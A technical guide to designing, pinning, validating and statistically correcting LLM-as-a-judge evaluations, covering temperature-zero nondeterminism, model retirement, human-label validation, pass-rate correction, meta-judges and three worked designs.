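Setting the temperature to zero, the usual way to make decoding deterministic, removes deliberate randomness but not differences in arithmetic. Computers round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

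A cloud server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. This makes only a tiny difference to the results, but it can affect which token the judge picks when two have nearly equal probabilities. If the judge writes an explanation first, one changed word can alter the rest of the explanation and the verdict.

*GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large open-weight model gave 80 different replies to one prompt in 1,000 runs at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies were identical when the software did the arithmetic the same way for every batch size. Running the model this way lowers a server's throughput by about 33%, which would raise the local cost per verdict by about half. Hosted APIs don't guarantee identical replies, so full repeatability is an advantage of running the judge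 locally, though the builder has to set it up.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often LLM judges change their verdicts when the same comparison is repeated. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared the same stored answers from ten models with a fixed baseline, ten times each, at temperature zero. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs in which the verdict on an item differed. On Arena-Hard, it was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

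Haiku's low flip rate may not carry over to other comparisons. The rate was 2.9% in a pilot where Haiku compared two Gemini models directly. The baseline in the main test was an old GPT-4 model, which probably made many of those comparisons easier, and the pilot also used a different verdict format. The platform may also have reused some stored replies, which would make every judge look more stable than it is.

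Most of this noise averages out over a whole benchmark. With Gemini as judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs. With the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the pairs of runs. Verdicts on single items can still be very unstable. In Yagubyan's test at temperature zero, GPT-4.1 mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 7 of 29 tasks, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

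Higher temperatures make single scores noisier but don't necessarily change the ranking. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the scores grew from 0.07 to 1.01 points, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the true order stayed near 0.88. This is reassuring for builders whose judge no longer accepts temperature zero.

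The effect is smaller on some tasks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that when DeepSeek-V3.2 marked structured physics questions, its average error was nearly the same at every temperature. Individual marks can change even when the average error doesn't, so a team that acts on single marks should check those separately.

### Retirement and silent changes

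Replacing the judge model can change the results more than rerunning the same judge does. In Ayyagari's test, switching the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 reversed the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models. Switching from Gemini to one of the Sonnet judges reversed 8 to 13. These counts are approximate, partly because a length limit cut off some of the answers.

A builder may have no choice about when to switch models. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study. Supporting services can disappear too. In June 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Evals, its platform for running evaluations.

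Other changes happen without a new model name. OpenAI's "chat-latest" label points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and the company moved it to a new version in June, August and October 2026. A model with a specific name can change too. In September, OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, kept both names and advised customers to rerun affected evaluations. Some models have no dated version to choose. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists a default snapshot with the same undated name as the model.

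A newer version may also be a worse judge. Tang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was less accurate than Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. They suggest that the newer model, which sets the length of its own reasoning, often reasons too briefly before giving a verdict.

### Pinning, logging and re-testing

Pinning a judge means keeping unchanged every part of it that the builder controls. For a cloud judge, these parts are the most specific model name available, the prompt, the reasoning effort and the output limit. For a local judge, they also include the weights file, its numerical precision, the serving software and the type of hardware. Requiring a fixed output format also helps. In Ayyagari's pilot, about 24% of Gemini's free-text replies contained no readable verdict, and a fixed format nearly eliminated the problem.

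The log should record these settings for every run, along with the date, the raw reply, the number of tokens and any version name the provider returns. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is a good example. It gives the API names, reasoning effort, output limits and query dates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and counts refusals separately from unreadable replies. If the two were counted together, a judge that starts refusing certain questions could appear to have a formatting problem.

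A team that re-tests the judge on a fixed set of answers also needs to measure the judge's normal noise. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Suppose the flip rate is 5% on 200 comparisons. Two runs of an unchanged judge should then differ on about 10 verdicts, and more than about 16 would be unusual. If a weekly run differs on 30, the judge has probably changed, and the team should compare it with human labels again before using its results. For pointwise scores, the team should also watch the average for drift.

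When a provider announces a model's retirement, the team should run the old and new judges on the same answers while both are still available. It can also keep an open-weight judge for comparison, even if it uses a cloud model for daily judging. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for reproducible evaluation, uses Gemma 4 31B as the judge in its comparison of open models. A team that stores the weights and software can run the same judge on the same answers years later. A new gap between the stored judge's verdicts and the cloud judge's suggests that the cloud judge has changed.

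## Checking the judge: human labels and judges of judges

Re-testing shows whether a judge's verdicts have changed, but to learn whether they were right, a team has to compare them with human labels or with answers that a program can verify. Some researchers also use a meta-judge, a model that evaluates another judge's verdicts, reasoning or rubric.

### Validating a judge against people

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets out a procedure for studies that combine human and LLM grading. A slightly adapted version has five steps:

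1. Fix the whole instrument, including the threshold, and do all tuning on separate answers. A team that adjusts the prompt after looking at the labelled sample will underestimate the judge's errors.
2. Draw a random sample of the answers the judge will face, with enough from each group that the team wants to compare. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per group and sets 15 as the minimum.
3. Have two or more people label each answer independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the system.
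4. Measure how well the people agree with one another, then settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Compare the judge with the settled labels, overall and within each group.

An audit in *Dear Algo* shows why the fourth step matters. The judge labelled posts as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to a user's request, and the audit tested a strict rule that admits only posts the judge labelled relevant. Six people gave 900 ratings to 300 pairs of requests and posts. They were unanimous on only 118 pairs, and their kappa was 0.25. A seventh rater settled 178 of the other pairs, and the researchers dropped the remaining four. By these settled labels, 84 of the 89 admitted posts (94%) were relevant. Two other ways of combining the ratings gave 88% and 86%.

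The sample also needs weighting, because the audit deliberately included extra posts with the rarer labels. In the raw sample, the judge admitted only 84 of the 176 posts that people called relevant, or 48%. But each admitted post in the sample represents about 361 posts in the full set, while each rejected one represents 25 or 118, depending on its label. With those weights, the judge admitted about 76% of the relevant posts.

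### Checking the figure the team will report

A judge that orders answers well may still report a very inaccurate pass rate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 judge set-ups on AI answers to workplace tasks. People with experience in each occupation had rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. These human raters accepted 61.1% of the answers, while the judges accepted anywhere from 3.0% to 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and a fine-tuned judge ordered pairs of answers correctly about equally often (just under 60%), but Opus accepted 3% of answers and the fine-tuned judge accepted about 90%.

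Matching the average score isn't enough either. GPT-OSS-120B's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but it accepted 78.4% of the answers because its scores bunched near the threshold. A team that reports a pass rate should therefore validate the pass rate itself.

Changing only how a judge receives the answers can also mean that an earlier validation no longer holds. Lyu and Thompson gave one fine-tuned judge worked examples and showed it several answers together instead of one at a time. Its average score went from 1.21 points above the workers' average to 0.65 points below it. The judge ranked individual answers better, but the correlation between its average scores for whole tasks and the workers' averages fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

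A new judge or prompt doesn't necessarily require new human labels, because the team can run it on answers that people have already labelled, as long as nobody used those answers for tuning. A new generator usually does require new labels, as Landesberg and Narayan's calibration tests showed.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives an example in which Gemma 4 31B judged two smaller models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality with Youden's J, the share of right answers it passes plus the share of wrong answers it fails, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has 0. J was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's verdicts put it 11.5 points behind.

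Good overall agreement can hide smaller differences of this kind. Arawjo averaged six judges' grades for 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. On a random sample, the grades had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. The judges' grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human grades for the same essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

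In Arawjo's simulations of 1–5 ratings, such false findings were most common when agreement was very high, at a weighted kappa of 0.8 to 0.9, probably because even a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when a judge makes little random error.

Checking a judge by group also covers only the groups in the sample. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to correct judges group by group, but warns that the correction may not protect groups missing from the labelled data.

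### Correcting a pass rate

Once a team knows how often the judge makes each kind of error, it can correct the pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of bad ones (its specificity). If 60% of all answers are good, the judge passes 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of the total correctly and 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% wrongly, so the observed pass rate is 66%. Solving the same equation for the share of good answers gives:

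true pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.60, or 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening.

With these error rates, the observed pass rate is too high when fewer than 75% of answers are good and too low when more are. It also shrinks differences, so a real improvement of 10 points looks like 6. An observed pass rate below 30% would give a negative corrected rate. That can happen by chance in a small sample, but it may also mean that the judge's error rates have changed.

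The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the team has only estimated the error rates. Its variance is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate over n verdicts, and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity q₁ is estimated from m₁ good answers, and the specificity q₀ from m₀ bad ones. The denominator is J squared, so a poor judge makes the interval much wider.

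Suppose the judge has given verdicts on 1,000 answers, and people have labeled a random 200 of them, 120 as good and 80 as bad. The corrected rate is then 60%, plus or minus 10 points. Even unlimited verdicts would reduce this margin only to 8.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate, 1,000 verdicts | 66% | 63–69% |
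| Pass rate corrected for error rates | 60% | 50–70% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 53–67% |
| Human labels and verdicts combined | 60% | 54–66% |

The raw interval is the narrowest, but it misses the true rate. Using the 200 labels alone gives a better estimate than using them to correct the judge. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than 85% on both before correction can beat using the same labels directly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

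### Combining labels and verdicts

The last row of the table uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in the sample:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

If the judge passes 66% of all answers but 69% of the labelled ones, the labelled answers are probably slightly better than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ is estimated from the data and is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts are only weakly related to the human labels.

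Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all answers))

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the example, ρ² is about 0.385, so the 200 labels are equivalent to 200 / (1 − 0.385 × 0.8), or about 289 labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. In the essay study, a corrected test based on this method no longer found a difference between topics (p = 0.31). Across 300 random samples of labels, the corrected analysis gave a false finding 3.7% of the time, the same rate as with human labels alone.

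A weak judge adds little to human labels, however many verdicts it gives. In the workplace study, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings, which could narrow an interval by only about 4%. In *The RAT* (2026), a GPT-4o mini judge passed many bad answers, and large numbers of its verdicts could not replace even a modest number of human labels.

### When a correction makes the result worse

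The combined method needs labels from the same batch of answers as the verdicts. The error-rate formula still works if a new batch has a different share of good answers, so Lee and colleagues favour it for teams that reuse an old labelled set. But the formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test. Using one set of error rates for both models put Qwen 21.8 points ahead of Gemma 3, which was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. The combined method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 13.7 points when the true gap was 4.8. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, sharing error rates produced a false gap of 5.7 points, even though the judge's J did not differ clearly between them.

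*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in the human labels also carry over into the correction. Suppose 60% of answers are good and the judge is always right, but people mislabel one answer in ten. Measured against their labels, the judge appears to pass 93% of good answers and fail 86% of bad ones. The judge's figure of 60% is accurate, but correcting it with these rates gives 58%, the share that people labelled good. The paper shows how to remove this error if the team knows the labellers' error rates and the labellers' mistakes are independent of the judge's.

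### Scoring and filtering verdicts

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not which of the unlabelled verdicts are wrong. A meta-judge tries to find them. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, built a system that works in three steps:

1. People write a basic rubric for evaluating verdicts. GPT-4 expands it into seven criteria and sets their weights. Accuracy and logic count for 20% each, completeness and relevance for 15% each, and fairness, clarity and impact for 10% each.
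2. One or more meta-judges read the question, the two answers, and the judge's verdict and explanation, then score each criterion from 1 to 5.
3. The system keeps verdicts with a weighted score above 4.5 and discards the rest.

The researchers tried four models as meta-judges of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench. They then combined the two they considered best, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

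| How the system selected verdicts | Precision (share of kept verdicts that were right) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o mini gave its own verdicts one overall score | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, long version of the seven criteria | 70.2% |
| Two meta-judges, after a discussion | 72.6% |
| Two meta-judges, average score | 75.6% |
| Two meta-judges, majority vote | 77.3% |

The last result is less impressive than it looks. With two meta-judges, a majority requires both, so this is the strictest filter. Li and colleagues don't report how many verdicts it kept, but its 79.07% precision on the 154 knowledge questions fits only 34 correct out of 43 or 68 out of 86. So the filter discarded at least 44% of those verdicts, and a person or another judge would have to decide those cases. The researchers also chose the two meta-judges using the same 350 verdicts, which probably inflates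 the result.

The scoring rule also lets high scores on other criteria make up for weak accuracy. A verdict with 3 out of 5 for accuracy and full marks for everything else scores 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6, so it passes. A separate minimum for accuracy would prevent this.

### Critiquing the rubric

A meta-judge can also improve a rubric. It reads the rubric along with cases where the judge and people disagreed, points out unclear or irrelevant criteria, and suggests new wording. The team then needs to test the new version on labelled cases that the meta-judge has not seen.

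A more detailed rubric is not always better. Li and colleagues refined a rubric with GPT-4's help and tested a short and a long version. The long one raised precision for Claude from 67.5% to 70.2% but slightly lowered it for the other three models. They suggest that criteria such as fairness and relevance may have hurt results on coding, where they hardly apply.

### Training a judge on judgments of its judgments

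Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, review several ways to use a meta-judge in training. In one of them, Meta-Rewarding by Wu and colleagues, a single Llama 3 8B model plays every role:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt.
2. It judges them, producing several verdicts on the same answer.
3. As meta-judge, it compares pairs of those verdicts in both orders and picks the better one.
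4. Direct preference optimization then trains the model on the preferred and rejected answers and verdicts.

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which measures the quality of its answers rather than its judging, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Its judgments also agreed more with those of human evaluators, but the gains shrank in later rounds. The judge gave high scores so often that many answers tied, the meta-judge kept some position bias, and the model's judging improved little on answers from other models.

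Silva and colleagues also describe Self-Rationalization, by Trivedi and colleagues, which trains a judge on pairs of better and worse verdicts. One version picks the better verdict by comparing each verdict's score with a known correct score. That version's training signal comes from outside the model, whereas Meta-Rewarding uses the model's own preferences.

### Who checks the meta-judge?

A meta-judge is an LLM judge, so it needs checking too. Adding more models to the chain helps only if their errors differ or if each check is easier than the judgment before it.

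Shared errors weaken a second check just as they weaken a panel. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes/no questions, and the team keeps only the verdicts on which they agree. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of those verdicts are right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84%, and only 86% of those are right. If they make the same errors, they always agree, and the second judge adds nothing. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation close to 0.5 among leading models.

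Experiments with meta-judges show a similar limit. In the study by Li and colleagues, precision rose only from 50.3% to 51.8% when Llama 3.1 8B checked its own verdicts, but reached 67.8% with GPT-4o as the meta-judge. The study did not test whether GPT-4o would have done as well judging the answers itself, which would have made the first judge unnecessary. Silva and colleagues also cite work by Ma and colleagues in which meta-judges that combined several verdicts were about as consistent as a single judge under bias tests and showed slightly less position bias.

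Checking a verdict can be easier than reaching one when the verdict points to something specific. If a judge claims that a summary contradicts the third paragraph of a report, the meta-judge only has to compare the summary with that paragraph. If the judge calls one essay more insightful than another, the meta-judge has to read both essays and judge them itself. A fluent explanation can then make a wrong verdict more convincing. Silva and colleagues conclude that stacking LLM judges has limited value, because the models share biases and mostly check internal consistency instead of truth.

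Judges of judges must eventually be checked against something other than another model's judgment. For mathematics and code, that can be a known answer or a test that the program must pass. For tone or usefulness, it has to be human labels, because the judge is meant to predict people's reactions. Li and colleagues present meta-judging as a way to do without human labels, which they argue are unreliable on problems too hard for people, but their experiment still relied on JudgeBench's answer key to show that the meta-judges worked.

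Each extra judge also needs human labels, some to set its threshold or weight and others to check that it helps. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore treats panel size as a question of how to allocate a limited number of labels. A team with 200 labels can test one meta-judge properly, but it can't reliably choose among dozens of combinations.

### What a meta-judge costs

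A meta-judge has to read more than the original judge did. Suppose the judge reads 700 tokens and writes a 300-token explanation. The meta-judge reads 2,000 tokens, including that explanation and a long rubric, and writes 300. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's normal price, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Cost per verdict | Cost of 5,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with explanation | $0.0044 | $22 |
| One meta-judge, added cost | $0.007 | $35 |
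| Two independent meta-judges, added cost | $0.014 | $70 |
| Two meta-judges with a discussion, added cost | About $0.028 | About $140 |

The last row uses Li and colleagues' estimate that a discussion doubles the cost. If two independent meta-judges reject half of the verdicts, each verdict that is kept costs $0.037 in total, more than eight times the cost of the original verdict.

The $70 for two meta-judges would also pay for two hours of human labelling at $35 an hour, or 120 labels at one minute each. For a team that only reports a pass rate, the labels are the better purchase. A meta-judge is more useful when individual verdicts have consequences and people can review the ones it rejects. The team should also have people label a random sample of the verdicts the meta-judge accepts, because nobody would otherwise see the errors among them.

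## How the choices constrain each other, with three worked designs

A builder can describe a judge separately on each of the seven dimensions that Al Masoud and colleagues call orthogonal. With two options per dimension, this gives 128 possible combinations. But the builder can't choose each option independently, because some combinations are impossible and others work worse than the separate choices would suggest.

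Of the five works that Al Masoud and colleagues' table lists as running a judge locally, four supply outside knowledge, and the same four combine several criteria. Of the five listed with a cloud judge, one supplies outside knowledge and none is listed as combining criteria. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, and one work appears in both groups. But the pattern has a plausible explanation. Al Masoud and colleagues note that small local models store less knowledge and reason less well, and they suggest retrieval, ensembling and fine-tuning as remedies.

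### What one choice rules out

The firmest limits come from access to the model. A builder needs to run the model's weights to read its activations, and can't read them through an ordinary API. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which covers 64 models, reads a judge's preference by recording its activations, averaging over the order of the answers and fitting a probe. Even with the weights, the builder still needs to show the judge the answers in both orders.

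Token probabilities are available from more models, but getting them may mean giving up both reasoning and the fixed output format that keeps verdicts readable, as the developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* found.

Pairwise scoring needs two candidates, so a pairwise judge cannot estimate from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. The candidates can be partial answers, as in a step-level search.

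Adding a reference answer makes pointwise scoring partly a comparison, because the judge now reads two answers, one of which the prompt labels correct. The score then depends on which reference the team chose. In the news-summary test by Kumar and colleagues, adding a reference summary removed most of the benefit of seeing the article. They suggest that the judge defaults to the easier comparison between two short texts, but they did not test this explanation. Pairwise scoring can also use references. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has the judge pick which of two candidates is closer to the reference in quality and content.

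Using a reference also restricts the choice of model, because some judges disregard references that contradict their own knowledge. A larger model does not necessarily fix this. When Lee and colleagues swapped true references for false ones, accuracy fell further for Qwen2.5 32B than for the 7B version, and further for Qwen3 30B than for the 4B version. Reasoning models tend to follow references better, but their token probabilities are less useful.

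Even when one choice doesn't rule out another, it can change the other's effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked ten models under 12 combinations of prompt and rating scale. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 came first in four combinations and ninth in two others. For sentiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the top three on 7-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. Many of the models were close in quality, so small changes could move them several places. Still, a model that did well in someone else's design may not be the best for a different prompt and scale.

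| Choice | What it limits | Usual way round |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations | The model, since the builder must be able to run the weights | An open-weight model on a rented server |
| Reading token probabilities | The model, and often reasoning and output format | Stated confidence, or repeated runs |
| Reasoning before the verdict | The information in the grade's token probabilities | Averaging several runs |
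| Pairwise or listwise scoring | Use before any answer exists | A separate predictor of reliability |
| A small local judge | How much the judge knows | References, documents or fine-tuning |
| A reference answer | Tasks with many valid answers, and live questions | The source document |
| One call per criterion | Live use, where each call adds cost and possibly waiting time | One call for the whole rubric |
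| A meta-judge | Bare verdicts, since it needs reasons to check | Human labels on a random sample |

### Three illustrative designs

The designs below are illustrations, and a team with different data or risks could reasonably choose otherwise.

| Choice | Two releases | Clinic assistant | Live product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Text | Text | Token probabilities |
| Scoring | Pairwise, both orders | Pointwise | Pointwise |
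| Deployment | Cloud | Local | Cloud |
| Subject | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Criteria | One | Ten | One |
| Knowledge | Mostly the judge's own | References | The judge's own |
| Stage | After generation | After generation | After generation, before the user sees an answer |
| Judge calls | 1,000 | 500 or 5,000 a night | 4 per request |

None of the three uses a meta-judge. In each case, the team's first need is human labels to validate the judge itself.

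### Illustration 1: two releases on 500 prompts

A team wants to know whether a new release of its model is better than the old one. The two releases probably have similar styles and differ only slightly in quality, so scoring their answers separately would often produce ties. The judge therefore compares the two answers to each prompt in both orders, which takes 1,000 calls.

The prompts contain nothing confidential, so the team can use a strong cloud model, preferably from a different developer than the models it judges, to reduce self-preference. The judge's written verdict is enough because the team needs only an average. The team is deciding between two releases, so it asks the judge only which answer serves the user better. The judge relies on its own knowledge, except that the team supplies a checked reference for prompts with one right answer.

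The two verdicts on a prompt count as one result. With 500 results, the new release's win rate has a margin of error of up to 4.4 percentage points. Treating the verdicts as 1,000 independent results would wrongly shrink the margin to 3.1 points.

This design is most likely to mislead if the new release's style differs from the old one's. A more assertive release could win 55% of comparisons without being any better, and testing on more prompts would not correct this.

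The validation figure is the gap between the judge's win rate and people's on an earlier pair of releases, and it should be close to zero. Suppose people compared the earlier pair on 200 prompts and disagreed with the judge on 30% of them. The gap then has a margin of about 8 points. Combining this with the 4.4-point margin for the new comparison gives about 9 points. Even if the measured gap is zero, a win rate of 55% is therefore weak evidence that the new release is better, and 60% is fairly good evidence. This assumes that the judge is no more biased towards the new release than it was on the earlier pair. If people instead compared the new pair on 200 prompts, their verdicts alone would have a margin of about 7 points, so the judge saves labour mainly when the team reuses it for many releases.

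The design has stopped working if the judge prefers a release but people who spot-check the answers, without knowing which release produced them, do not. An earlier warning is that the verdict changes with the order of the answers on a growing share of prompts.

A cloud judge will also be retired at some point. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. Replacing the judge does little harm to a single comparison, because the same judge evaluates both releases, but the team has to repeat the validation with the new judge.

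### Illustration 2: a clinic's document assistant, checked every night

A clinic's assistant answers questions about patients' letters, such as the dose of a drug or the date of the next appointment. Every night it answers the same 500 questions, and a judge grades the answers. The questions have to stay fixed because each one needs a reference answer, and staff could not write 500 new reference answers a day.

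The letters are confidential, so the judge runs on the clinic's own hardware. A local judge can still be good. In the test by Han and colleagues, the four judges that agreed unusually closely with human graders all had open weights, including Gemma 3 27B, which had a kappa of 0.81. Scoring is pointwise because the clinic wants to know whether the answers are good enough, not whether they are better than last night's. A local judge could return token probabilities, but this design uses the written verdicts of a reasoning model, because such a model is more likely to follow the references.

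The judge in *BenGER* also uses a reference solution and ten criteria, with the candidate's author hidden, but it is a cloud model.

The clinic can check all ten criteria in one call, for 500 calls a night, or use a separate call for each criterion, for 5,000. When Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods, separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for two of their three judges, and accuracy was mostly similar. But switching methods changed the verdict on 12% to 24% of individual criteria, compared with 7% to 14% when they repeated the single-call method. The clinic should therefore not switch methods partway through a series of results.

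Separate calls let the judge check most criteria against the reference, but check for invented facts against the letter alone, so the reference can't interfere. At one verdict a second, 5,000 calls take 83 minutes, which is acceptable overnight. The clinic should put the answer and the reference first in the prompt and the criterion last, so that calls about the same case share a long beginning that the cache can reuse. In Rao and Callison-Burch's requests, the criterion came before the text to be graded, so the cache could reuse little more than the fixed opening.

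This design could mislead mainly through incomplete references. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that relied on references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left something out. An assistant that improves by mentioning more true details could therefore score worse.

Before the clinic uses the judge, the most important figure to measure is the share of serious errors, such as a wrong dose, that it catches. If the judge catches all 59 serious errors in a test sample, the clinic can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such errors overall. If it misses one, the clinic needs a sample of 93 to be equally confident of that rate. Serious errors are rare, so staff may have to plant some, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

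The clinic should repeat this test after any change to the prompt, even if accuracy looks the same. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced a minimal prompt with a detailed one, wrong answers marked right fell from 81% to 52% of all errors, while overall accuracy hardly changed. A later edit could just as easily raise that share.

If scores on the 500 cases keep rising but staff see no improvement in fresh cases, the assistant has probably become tuned to the test, and the design has stopped working. The judge should also regrade about 50 stored answers every night. If many of those verdicts change, the judge or its software has changed, and that night's result is weak evidence about the assistant.

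### Illustration 3: the best of four answers in a live product

A product generates four answers to each request and shows the user one. The judge's calls now add to the waiting time, so the number of rounds matters as well as the number of calls. The token figures are based on an assumed 400 tokens per answer and 300 for the question and instructions.

| Method | Judge calls | Rounds | Input tokens |
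|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 4 | 1 | 2,800 |
| Knockout, both orders | 6 | 2 | 6,600 |
| All pairs, both orders | 12 | 1 | 13,200 |

This design begins with four pointwise calls. More calls do not guarantee a better choice. In Landesberg's small tests with four candidates, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring, and Landesberg estimates that comparing only four of the pairs would too.

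Pointwise scoring is prone to ties, so the team uses a cloud model that returns token probabilities and computes an expected score. The scale runs from 1 to 9 so that each grade is a single digit. The judge does not reason first, which saves time and may not reduce accuracy. In one of Landesberg's tests, on 300 prompts, reasoning raised the output from 6 tokens to 287 while accuracy fell from 39% to 35%.

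If the judge returns only text, the team can have it score each answer once, then rescore the top two when their scores are close. In Landesberg's simulation this took 7.7 calls per prompt on average and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0%. Scoring every answer five times took 20 calls and reached 51.4%. The rescoring calls come after the first round, so the user waits longer.

A live question has no reference answer. If the judge wrote one, the verdict would take longer, and a wrong reference would mislead the judge, as *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found. The judge therefore uses its own knowledge and a single criterion, overall quality, which keeps the number of calls at four.

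This design could mislead the team if the judge can tell easy requests from hard ones but not good answers from bad ones. The risk is greater with a very cheap judge. Measured against GPT-5.2's scores, GPT-5-mini captured 52% of the possible gain, while GPT-4.1-nano captured only 2% despite an overall correlation of 0.49.

The team should therefore measure the captured gain before launch, using human-labelled sets of four answers from the product's own generator. In Landesberg's data, capturing half of the gain required a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and capturing three quarters required 0.76. The answers the judge chooses should also beat the generator's greedy answer.

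After launch, the product can show a randomly chosen candidate for a small share of requests. If users stop rating the judge's choices above these random ones, the judge is no longer helping. A rise in the share of requests with nearly equal top scores is an earlier warning, especially after an update to the generator. A better generator may produce four answers so similar that choosing among them adds little. The team can then generate one answer and skip the judge, which saves three answers and four judge calls per request.
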